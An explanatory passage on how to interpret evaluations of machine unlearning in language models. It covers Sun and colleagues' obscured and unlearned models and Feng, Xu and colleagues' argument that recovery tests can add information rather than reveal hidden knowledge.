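The obscured model's 37% is well above the 20% expected from guessing, but it is an average of very different results. Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five pairs of people. For one pair, the score rose from 49% to 72% after training that should have obscured the facts. Retained knowledge alone can't explain an increase, so the false passages may have made some wrong options less attractive. The published percentages imply that the models got 59 of 199 questions (30%) right for the other four pairs. That would be significantly above 20% if the questions were independent, but they concern only eight people.

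Some right answers may also come from clues in the names, like the botanist's Swedish surname. A model with no information about Wattenbach beyond the name might still choose a German birthplace.

The obscured model said "yes" to every yes-no question about the people it was supposed to forget, so these answers can't show what it knew. The multiple-choice scores suggest that it retained some facts. The other model's yes-no answers give a d′ of about 0.5, but only 23 questions had a true answer filled in. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1, so the model might have had anywhere from no knowledge to a moderate amount.

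The model's multiple-choice score is more informative. It got about 45 of 238 questions right, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 24%. If it either knew an answer or guessed with a 20% chance of being right, the top of that interval implies that it knew at most about 5% of the answers. On this evidence, its frequent disclaimers were mostly accurate.

But the researchers had trained the model to produce the result they tested for. A model could learn to spread its choices evenly whenever a question mentions Wattenbach, whether or not it still stores his birthplace. There is some sign of this side effect, since accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related facts that the model was supposed to keep fell from 77% to 63%, compared with 73% for the obscured model.

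Equal probabilities are also not quite what the definition requires. A model that had never encountered Wattenbach would probably favour German towns, so comparing the unlearned model with such a model would be a better test than comparing it with an even spread. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that names can suggest nationalities and say that there is no clear boundary between unlearning and obscuring.

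### When the evaluation adds information

A chance-level score doesn't prove that a fact is gone. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a model that scored 29.9% on four-option questions after unlearning. When other researchers altered the model again, it scored 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. Unlearning may have only hidden the knowledge, but Feng and colleagues argue that such evaluations often can't show whether the model still had it or learned it during the evaluation.

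They tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5, a small model released before these authors were invented, trained on up to 500 of the questions. Its score then rose on questions about other authors in the set, whose details it had never seen, so it must have learned something about how the questions or answers were written. An evaluation that trains an unlearned model on similar questions could therefore raise its score without restoring any forgotten facts.

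Text added to a question can also raise a score. In one evaluation, researchers put 100 extra tokens before each question, and the unlearned model got about 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions right. Feng and colleagues calculated that specifying that many right answers would take about 1,430 bits of information and that 100 tokens could carry about 1,500, so the added text could in principle have supplied the answers. But the researchers had prepared the text using fewer than ten questions, so it couldn't simply have been a list of answers to the rest.

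Feng and colleagues also ran a direct test, in which they gave an ordinary model that had not undergone unlearning an added text prepared with the help of a model that had memorised the test answers. The ordinary model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The text may have supplied information about the answers or helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, a similar increase in an unlearned model would not prove that unlearning had hidden the facts.

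Scores also depend on how evaluators read the model's answer. In another comparison, added text almost restored an unlearned model's original score when evaluators used letter probabilities, but helped little when they used the text of the answers. A high forced-choice score may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would write in response to an open question.

These objections weaken the evidence for hidden knowledge, but they don't show that unlearning worked. A better evaluation would also test a similar model that never learned the facts, using the same questions, options and changes. If both models improve equally, the evaluation probably caused the improvement, but if the unlearned model improves much more, it probably retained some of the facts.
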